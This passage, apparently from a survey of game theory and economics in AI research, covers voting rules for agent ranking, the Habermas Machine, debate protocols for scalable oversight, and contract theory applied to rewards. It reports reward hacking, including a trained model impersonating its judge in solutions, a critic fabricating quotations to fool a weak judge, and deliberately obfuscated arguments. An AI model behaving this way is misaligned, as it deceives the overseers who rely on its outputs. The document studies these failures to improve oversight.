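1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

where r_i and r_j are their ratings. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, on which 400 points correspond to a score difference of about 2.3. Elo therefore gives equal ratings to rock, paper and scissors, and predicts that each beats the others half the time.

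Near-copies of an agent can also distort the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues considered three agents, A, B and C. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time, because the many close matches with copies of B outweigh the lopsided matchup between A and C. AI developers release many versions of the same model, so this could easily happen on a public leaderboard.

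The researchers compared voting rules by three properties. A rule should pick a Condorcet winner if there is one. It should give the same result when someone adds near-copies of an option. And if two separate groups of voters would choose the same winner, the combined group should choose it too.

| Voting rule | Condorcet winner | Near-copies | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, Borda, plurality | No | No | Yes |
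| Copeland, Kemeny–Young | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No deterministic rule can have both the first property and the third. The maximal lottery can have both because it can choose at random. To get a full ranking from it, Lanctot and colleagues removed the agents it gave a positive probability, ran the lottery again on those that remained, and repeated this until none were left. Agents that beat one another in a cycle end up on the same level. In a complex seven-player game, voting methods predicted results better than Elo did.

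A rating for each agent is more convenient than a list of levels. Lanctot, Larson, Maura-Rivero and others later devised Soft Condorcet Optimization, which won the best paper award at a 2025 conference on multi-agent systems. Like Elo, it gives each agent a number, but it tries to choose numbers that rank as few pairs of agents as possible differently from the votes. The count of misordered pairs changes in sudden jumps, which makes it hard to minimise, so the method replaces each jump with a smooth curve, which is why it is called "soft".

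The 100 voters in the first example express 300 pairwise preferences. The order A, B, C contradicts 98 of these and B, A, C contradicts 100, so an exact count of mistakes ranks A first. Elo ranks B first because its fitting procedure penalizes a confident wrong prediction more than a slightly wrong one, so the unanimous preference for B over C raises B's rating. The newer method penalizes all mistakes roughly equally.

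*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), by other researchers, also uses the maximal lottery to evaluate agents. But according to Khalaf and colleagues, leaderboards such as LMArena still fitted Bradley–Terry models in early 2026.

### The Habermas Machine

Another group at Google DeepMind built a voting rule into the Habermas Machine, a working system that writes statements people with different political views can all endorse. The team published the system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024. Its members included Christopher Summerfield, an experimental psychologist at Oxford, and Michiel Bakker, who later took a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), the team's own reassessment, lists both men under their universities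 and Google DeepMind but gives no dates for these affiliations.

A session takes about 15 minutes per question and goes like this:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A generative model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
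4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The participants rank several statements produced in this way and write critiques of the one that comes first.
6. The system repeats the process with the critiques included, and the participants choose between the original and revised statements.

The voting rule is the Schulze method. It compares each pair of options by the chains of majority wins leading from one to the other, where a chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. An option wins if its strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. With the nine voters in the cycle, A beats B with seven votes, while B's only chain back to A runs through C and includes a win with just five. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of six, and C beats A with five, so A wins. The maximal lottery would have picked C more often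 than A, so the two rules can differ a good deal when there is no Condorcet winner.

A 2022 predecessor by Bakker and colleagues combined predictions of how strongly each person would approve, instead of rankings. They tried several formulas, from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. According to Tessler and colleagues, this approach is simpler to compute, but it assumes that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and people might exaggerate to gain influence. The Schulze method avoids both problems by ignoring strength of feeling, which critics of majority rule want to include.

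Both models started from Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The team trained them on responses from 2,110 people in the UK, recruited through a crowd-sourcing platform. The reward model learned from their rankings, and the generative model learned from the statements they rated highly. The small reward model predicted rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model that the team had not trained for the task.

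*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that the experiments involved more than 5,700 participants. About 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, but the machine produced its statements in seconds rather than minutes. Groups were less divided after a session. The first statements represented majority and minority views in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority more than proportional weight. The team repeated the study with a demographically representative UK sample and got similar results.

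The team removed parts of the system and found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. This is some of the best evidence that voting theory can improve what a language model produces. But the election includes both the predicted rankings and the rule that combines them, so the result doesn't show how much that rule, the Schulze method, added. In a group of five, a simpler rule might often have picked the same statement.

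### Consensus as an aim

Zaghouani summarises several critics who reject the goal itself. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus conflicts with deliberation, understood as people's free exchange of reasons, and that Habermas never made agreement the goal of discussion. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing the training data, target and voting rule already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart add that technical fixes of this kind take the politics out of political questions. Zaghouani concludes that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of quality, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

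Revel, of Meta, and Pénigaud, of Yale, are more sympathetic in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025). They think such tools can help a group discover what it has in common, but warn against using them to make binding decisions, because a group has no single will that an algorithm could measure.

The 2026 reassessment partly answers these criticisms. Tessler and colleagues write that the statements should be proposals for people to revise or reject, and that "common ground" can include an agreed list of disagreements. They also acknowledge that participants never speak to each other, which may prevent them from building trust, and that the system relies on participants giving their honest opinions. Someone who learned how it works could misstate their views to shift the result. The system also does not check whether an opinion rests on false information.

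Larger groups pose a further difficulty. The experiments used groups of five or fewer, in which human mediators can still compete. A statement for 1,000 people might be bland or include views that nobody expressed, and no one could easily check it against 1,000 opinions. Tessler and colleagues treat this as a problem of scalable oversight. They suggest dividing the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining those statements ten at a time, and then combining the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every level. They had not tested this, and the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables might be lost in the first round.

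### Use outside research

One strand of this work used thousands of paid participants and two purpose-built models, which would have been expensive for a university. The colour experiments used an open model that, as Maura Rivero notes, runs on academic hardware. For those experiments, contact with Google DeepMind's work on Nash learning and agent evaluation was probably more useful than the company's resources. Academics without lab posts, such as Khalaf and colleagues at Harvard, have also worked on maximal lotteries.

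TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models, includes Nash learning. No frontier lab seems to have reported using maximal lotteries to train a released model. The Habermas Machine remains a research system. The reassessment discusses possible uses, from citizens' assemblies to university governance, but reports no official decision that relied on it.

In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Larson* (2026), Larson said of her work on tools that help groups reach agreement, "Do we have deployed tools? No." She explained that some voting rules with excellent properties are hard to compute and hard to explain even to experts. Her group had found that a very simple voting rule can be good enough if people first discuss the question in a well-designed way.

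## Game theory and AI debate at Google DeepMind

Like the maximal lottery, AI debate is based on a zero-sum game. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and each tries to win. Georgios Piliouras, a game theorist, helped develop the theory of debate at Google DeepMind.

In late 2023 Piliouras was a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind and an associate professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), according to SCAI's *Georgios PILIOURAS* (2023), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI. The university's current page, SUTD's *Georgios Piliouras*, lists him as an adjunct associate professor, which suggests that the lab has become his main employer. Neither page gives his hours. His papers on debate list only his Google DeepMind affiliation, not SUTD.

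He studies what happens when many agents learn and adapt to one another. They may settle into an equilibrium, but they can also cycle or behave chaotically.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at OpenAI. Two debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person has to judge only this last point, not every fact about both places.

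The proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, telling the truth should be a debater's best way to win, because its opponent could expose a lie. Irving and colleagues thought that only experiments could settle whether this holds for real questions and human judges.

To estimate what a weak judge could achieve in principle, they used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Suppose debater A states how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so A must also state the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and debater B points to it. A then splits that half, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left for the judge to check. With perfect play, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of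 problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

Perfect play may require unlimited computing power. In the paper's much more modest experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels.

### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, B has to know which half is wrong, but real debaters often won't know. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain this difficulty with a code review example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*.

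One model submits a large change to a program, and a second model reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

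This works because the reviewer has found the bug. Suppose instead that one of the change's ten modules contains a bug and neither model can identify which. The reviewer may have good evidence that the program fails, but it has to pick one module to dispute, and nine times out of ten it picks a sound one and loses. If the bug lies five levels down, with ten parts at each level, a reviewer that guesses will find it once in 100,000 debates.

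Researchers first ran into such arguments in experiments with human debaters. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They had fixed several other problems with the rules but had no solution to this one.

The mathematical version of the problem uses a number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but a dishonest debater can still claim that it is, divide the possible factors into intervals, and assert that no interval contains a factor. The opponent would have to factor the number to find the false assertion, and RSA encryption depends on this being practically impossible.

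### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by dropping the repeated splitting. One debater writes out every step of its argument, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Because every step can be inspected, the honest debater can always win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because the judge's work is also small and doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

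They extended this to questions on which people disagree. Suppose a model in a debate reviews the research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. The model must also estimate what share of people would agree about the flaw, say three-quarters. If the other debater disputes the estimate, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

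The number of ratings needed grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in individual judgements can change the final answer. The number of ratings doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it can be large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol bring it to about 20 million. Theorists seldom try to keep such constants low, so a practical version would probably need far fewer ratings, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

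Writing the argument takes more work. In the code review, the first model would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post by Brown-Cohen, points out that an argument people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when a version another AI system could judge is quite short.

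### Prover-estimator debate

The next protocol brings back the splitting but gives the second debater an easier task. This debater, the estimator, no longer has to find the error. It only has to give sensible probabilities, and the first debater, the prover, chooses what to dispute. A debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
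2. The prover declares this probability too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including the chances of different combinations being true.
4. A random draw from these probabilities gives an answer to each subclaim, and so to the question. The prover gains if its declaration in step 2 was right and loses if it was wrong.
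5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim as the question.
6. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Apart from a small initial reward when a draw from the estimator's first probability matches the prover's answer, the payments follow one formula:

prover's gain = s · (v − p)

Here p is the probability the estimator earlier gave the claim, and v is 1 if the answer comes out as yes and 0 if no. The sign s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

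If a program has one bug in ten modules, the estimator can give the whole program an almost certain chance of failing and each module a 90% chance of working. These estimates are consistent if the estimator expects exactly one module to be broken. A prover who can't find the bug has to pick a module blindly. If it declares the 90% estimate too low, it gains 0.1 when the module works and loses 0.9 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Declaring the estimate too high also averages zero, so hiding the bug no longer gives the prover an advantage.

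The estimator can't win by doubting everything either. If the program works and the estimator gives every module a 50% chance, an honest prover can pick any module, say the probability is too low, and gain 0.5 when a person confirms that it works. A dishonest estimator might still make small gains before the prover catches it, so the stakes rise by a constant factor each round. With a factor of four and three rounds of splitting, the final human judgement carries 64 times the stake of the first round.

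### The Stackelberg equilibrium and the estimator's cost

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. It takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival. In prover-estimator debate the prover leads, so it looks for

max over A, min over B, of E[V(A, B)]

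where A and B are the strategies of the prover and the estimator, and V is the prover's total gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that at such an equilibrium the prover answers almost all questions correctly, provided that it knows the answers and can split its arguments suitably.

They chose this equilibrium because their proof constructs an estimator for one particular prover. The estimator starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. If the prover can distinguish these probabilities from the truth, such as by noticing that database modules fail more often than the estimator predicts, the construction adjusts them to remove that advantage. A standard result about this kind of step-by-step learning limits the number of adjustments needed. The finished estimator makes them using the prover's own abilities, so it needs more computation than the prover but not the vastly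 greater amount required to find the bug.

Each adjustment in the construction compares the probabilities with the true answers, which nobody has. The proof therefore establishes that a good enough estimator exists, but developers still have to find one through training. The computing required is also "comparable" only if each claim is split into a few parts. With q subclaims per round, the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor q · 2^(3q), which is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten.

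### What stability demands

An honest prover also needs an argument that isn't too sensitive to any one part. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε. Arguments with a smaller ρ are more stable.

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one mistake would be enough, and ρ would be 50. If a program works only when all ten of its modules work, ρ is 10.

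Without stability, a dishonest estimator can split a large falsehood into many small ones. Even if all ten modules work, the estimator could give each a 90% chance of working and claim that one must be broken. The honest prover can then gain only 0.1 on any module it picks, which may not offset its earlier losses. An honest estimator gave the same probabilities for the broken program, so the protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments.

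This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability for usefulness but not for safety. An unstable argument can make a correct answer lose, but an incorrect answer still can't win. The safety guarantee covers only the prover's average gain over many questions, not the verdict on each one.

The loss of usefulness could be serious. A mathematical proof normally fails if any step fails, so long proofs are unstable. The researchers suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the parts that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

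### The correction of July 2026

In a footnote to the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Co-authors Lijie Chen (listed at UC Berkeley), Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun (both listed at UT Austin) found and fixed it. None of the three had co-authored the previous debate papers.

The definition of stability mistakenly used conditional probabilities instead of marginal ones. In the broken program, exactly one of the ten modules fails, so the marginal probability that a given module works, ignoring the others, is 90%. The conditional probability is calculated given the answers about the other modules, so if the other nine work, the probability that the tenth works is zero. The corrected definition limits changes in the marginal probabilities, and the protocol still works with it.

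The episode is good evidence that outside checking is useful. Three specialists without a listed lab post could find the error because the proof was public and checking it required no access to Google's models. Outsiders would have had much more trouble finding a comparable mistake in an experiment on an unreleased model. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show how many errors go unnoticed. A computer check might also have caught this error. The 2023 team had formally proved one of its main theorems in the proof language Lean, although mainly to learn the language.

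The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen but without Piliouras, published a simpler protocol in October in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and wins at once, or picks a subclaim at random, with more critical subclaims more likely to be chosen. The second debater needs to understand only the structure of the argument, not which part is false.

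If the first debater's answer is wrong, each random pick has at least a 1/ρ chance of landing on another false claim. Over d levels, the chance of catching the error is therefore at least

1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and five levels, each repetition has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a wrong answer, so about 3,000 repetitions would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would require about 9.5 billion judgements.

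The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees. It works for each question, not only on average, and honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol relying only on questions for information about human judgement can do much better for the same arguments. They expect training towards a dominant strategy to be more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they ran no experiments.

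### Experiments with people and language models

The strongest evidence for training by debate comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge decided whether each solution was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong.

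Peak accuracy was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers, so debate closed 45% of the small gap between the baseline and that model. More importantly, the baseline's accuracy fell later in training while its reward kept rising, whereas debate's accuracy stayed near its peak. The baseline model had learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by the time training was 30% complete.

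Debate training led to a different kind of cheating, in which the critic exploited the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, apparently because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

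Other experiments tested debate without training the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a format in which one model defends its own answer unopposed. The experiments used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic tasks. Debate raised the judge's score, an average of its performance on right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement.

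*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. Judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read an exchange, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of the exchange.

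| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The improvement among people is encouraging, but a single person was still wrong about 42% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's decline may have been due to chance. In some groups of similar AI judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority corrected theirs, which counts against the idea that truth has the advantage.

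Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of oversight game in 2025, and debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen model, according to Elasky and colleagues. All four became less reliable as the overseen model grew stronger. DeepSeekMath-V2, also from 2025, is the closest example of large-scale use of debate. Li and colleagues call its training debate-like because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

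None of these experiments used the full prover-estimator protocol, with probabilities for subclaims and repeated splitting, so they test its assumptions only indirectly. The theory treats the judge's answers as the truth, or at least as an unbiased sample of human opinion, but real judges have systematic weaknesses, and trained models find them. The theory also needs a second debater who can keep up with the first, and in two of the pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic was hardly better than the judge. None of these studies measured how stable real arguments are. Mathematics may be a poor place to look for stable arguments, although accuracy is easy to measure there because the correct final answer is known.

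### Game theory and complexity theory

Most of the techniques came from complexity theory. Research on interactive proofs provided the idea that a weak verifier can check a powerful prover, along with the methods of splitting a long computation and checking a single disputed step. Stability turned out to be the same as fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many parts of an input an algorithm must read.

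Piliouras also co-authored *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which calculates how much of a debate a judge must read. For a computation made of s elementary logical operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. With about a million operations, one debater writes down every result, the other uses 20 bits to point to a faulty operation, and the judge reads three more bits to check its output and two inputs, for a total of 23. The debaters in this result have unlimited computing power, and it includes no analysis of how they learn.

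Game theory supplied the payoffs, the choice of equilibrium and some practical advice on training. Because the prover moves first, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a well-trained opponent. Kenton and colleagues instead trained one model in both roles at once, splitting each batch about evenly between them. The estimator's construction uses online gradient descent, a method from the study of learning in games, which is close to Piliouras's field. The papers don't list individual contributions, so his share of the work is uncertain.

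Later work relies less on these ideas. The October protocol does not need a Stackelberg equilibrium, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, removes the second debater and uses proofs in which a single model convinces the judge. But a proof that honesty is the best strategy does not guarantee that training will reach it. Models that learn against each other may keep changing tactics without getting better, as a rock-paper-scissors player might go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycling by pitting solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other. Both improved early on and then levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling.

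## Contract theory and Gillian Hadfield's advisory post at OpenAI

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one person can get another to act on their behalf when no agreement covers every circumstance. Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, and the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote a paper applying it to the rewards that developers give AI systems. Hadfield also advised OpenAI on policy for about five years, but she had presented the paper before she took that post.

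Hadfield's curriculum vitae (2026) dates her OpenAI post from 2018 to 2023. It also lists a workshop presentation of *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* in December 2017 and a talk at OpenAI in March 2018. The full paper (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) came out in April. It gives Hadfield's affiliations as the University of Southern California and a research centre at Berkeley, and lists OpenAI only beside Hadfield-Menell's name. Slides from May, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting* (2018), don't link her to OpenAI either.

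Hadfield's post had begun by 15 August 2018, when Gordon's *Toronto homecoming for renowned law and economics scholar* described her as a senior policy adviser to OpenAI. Johns Hopkins University's *Gillian K. Hadfield* page gives 2019 as the starting year, which must be too late. A shorter version of the paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), lists OpenAI among her affiliations.

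The idea therefore can't have come from the post. Hadfield had written about incomplete contracts since 1990, and Paul Milgrom, whose work the paper draws on, sat on her thesis committee. Hadfield-Menell's link to OpenAI may have helped, and the paper may have helped Hadfield get the post, but there is no public evidence of either.

Hadfield kept her professorship while advising OpenAI, unlike the economists who took leave to join AI labs in 2026. Her hours and pay at OpenAI are not public. According to the *Bio* on her website, she is now a professor at Johns Hopkins and a part-time visiting researcher at Google.

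### Contracts and rewards with gaps

In a principal-agent problem, a principal hires an agent whose interests differ from the principal's and who often knows more about the work. The ideal solution is a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Real agreements are almost always incomplete contracts. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

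Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that a reward function is a contract of this kind. For example, OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game. The designers wanted it to race well but rewarded only its score, so it learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. The table gives the paper's main parallels.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps |
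|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the circumstance | The designer did not foresee a side effect |
| Drafting every clause costs too much | Engineering a fuller reward costs too much |
| A court could not verify what happened | No known method can train a system on the right reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | The designer plans to revise the reward later |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |

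They concluded that gaps in rewards are normal and mostly unavoidable, so designers should look for the best incomplete reward, just as economists look for the best incomplete contract. That reward may differ from what the designer values.

### The multitask model

The clearest example of this difference is a model that Bengt Holmström and Milgrom published in 1991. An agent has several tasks, and the principal can measure only some of them. Tying pay closely to measured results draws effort away from the other tasks, so the principal may do better by tying pay to those results more loosely or not at all.

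Suppose a teacher divides effort between test preparation, a, which the school can measure, and creative problem-solving, c, which it can't. Each unit of either is worth 15 in total, but the teacher, who cares about the pupils, acts as if it were worth 9. The effort costs the teacher

½(a² + ac + c²)

The middle term makes each task more tiring the more the teacher does of the other. If the school pays a bonus b for each unit of test preparation, the teacher chooses a and c to make this as large as possible:

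(9 + b)a + 9c − ½(a² + ac + c²)

The solution is a = 6 + 4b/3 and c = 6 − 2b/3. The last column of the table is the value of the teaching minus the cost of effort. It leaves out the bonus, which only moves money from the school to the teacher.

| Bonus | Test preparation | Creative work | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 126 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 132 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 126 |

If test preparation were the only task, the best bonus would be 6, which raises the teacher's 9 to the full 15. With two tasks, a bonus of 6 is no better than none, and the best bonus is 3. If creative work were worth 21 a unit, the best bonus would be zero. (Holmström and Milgrom's own model also includes luck in the measurements and the agent's dislike of risk.)

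Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew the same lesson for self-driving cars. A designer can easily reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may be better. They did not test this on an AI system.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the argument into a formal model of AI training. Their AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its output. If the developer values a quality at w and the evaluation rewards it at r, the system gives it the weight

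λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. A quality that the evaluation misses gets only (1 − λ)w. Wang and Huang proved that such qualities always get less effort than the developer would want, or at best the same amount.

Suppose a developer values working code and readable code equally, with w = 1 for both, but tests only whether the code works, with r = 1. If λ is ½, the weights are 1 for working code and ½ for readable code. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort is proportional to the square of the weight. The system then spends 80% of its effort on making the code work and 20% on making it readable, although the developer would prefer an even split.

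In the same example, if the developer stops rewarding working code (r = 0), the weights become equal and effort is again split evenly. The developer therefore has no reason to reward anything, because the model assumes that the system partly shares the developer's goals before any reward and always works equally hard. Wang and Huang also state that a measured quality gets too little effort if its reward is below its true value, but with r = ½, working code still gets 69% of the effort, which is too much. Their main theorem does not depend on this claim.

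They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 things to check, and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator with five checks per tool could cover up to 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The worry is plausible, although one test of the finished work can sometimes catch many faulty interactions at once.

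RLHF already has a rough equivalent of the weaker bonus in its penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty protects qualities that the reward model doesn't score, and raising its weight, β, makes the reward matter less. Developers adopted it for practical reasons, without needing contract theory.

### Norms as the missing terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield considered another idea more important than the multitask model, and illustrated it with an example from earlier AI safety research. A robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker would walk around the vase, even if their contract mentioned only boxes.

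Lawyers would say the worker's contract contains an implied term. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. Courts and customs fill gaps the employer never thought about, which is why people are willing to sign incomplete contracts.

The paper's main proposal is that AI systems should learn to fill gaps in the same way. A system would need to predict whether a community would condemn an action, and count predicted condemnation against the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield opposed building in a fixed list of values because the right action varies too much. If the boxes contain medical supplies for injured people, the worker should probably break the vase to save time, but perhaps not if the patients consider it sacred.

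They also distinguished learning norms from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, while a norm is a stable pattern in how a group judges and punishes behaviour. Someone may dislike a rule and still know that the group considers breaking it wrong. RLHF collects individual choices between answers, so it might miss this difference.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, gave a related reason not to rely on explicit rules. A company that maximises profit within the law often ends up at the edge of what is legal, so a small mistake in the law can cause real harm. They expected the same of AI systems and favoured broad principles that people interpret. Levine, Franklin and colleagues, in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), use "contract" in a sense that comes from moral philosophy rather than the economics of incomplete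 contracts. They ask what agreement people with different values would reach under ideal conditions.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A human worker has interests before signing a contract, and pay gives the worker a reason to do what the employer wants. Training changes the system itself, making some behaviour more likely and some less. A worker may neglect an unmeasured quality to save effort for tasks that pay better, while a trained model may neglect it because nothing in training favoured it. The result can look the same, but the remedy may differ, because a developer can try to change the system's aims, whereas an employer normally has to take the worker's aims as given.

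Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognised part of this difficulty. They noted that a designer and an AI system share a goal in principle, but argued that they conflict as soon as the stated reward differs from what the designer actually wants. This is a fair reply for a system that pursues its stated reward, but less convincing for a language model that has picked up habits from training without aiming for high reward.

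The second difference is that an AI system is harder to punish, because it has no savings from which to pay damages and no career to lose. The paper concedes that outside penalties are hard to transfer to AI and relies instead on an artificial version of guilt, a loss that the system assigns to actions it expects people to condemn. But someone has to train the system to predict condemnation and decide how heavily to weigh that prediction. The system could then learn to exploit errors in the prediction, as language models already exploit errors in reward models. The proposal therefore moves the gap to another part of the system without closing it.

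Language models have made the first half of the task easier than it looked in 2018. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can usually predict that people would object to a broken vase. Getting it to act on this knowledge when doing so would lower its reward is still an alignment problem.

Some other borrowed results also need care when applied to AI. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed that an employer who stays uninformed can encourage an employee to learn more, because the employee no longer expects to be overruled. With a powerful AI system, this would mean giving up some oversight in return for better performance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield presented this as a trade-off for designers to consider, and described all their suggestions for such systems as speculative.

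### Regulatory markets

Courts can still punish the company that builds an AI system, and Hadfield's best-known policy proposal, regulatory markets, deals with companies. She began giving talks on competing private regulators in 2016 and introduced regulatory markets in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. In December 2019 she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, applied the idea to AI. They published a fuller version as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026).

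The system would work like this:

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions at banks that use AI.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes.
3. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government audits the regulators to check that they keep meeting its goals.

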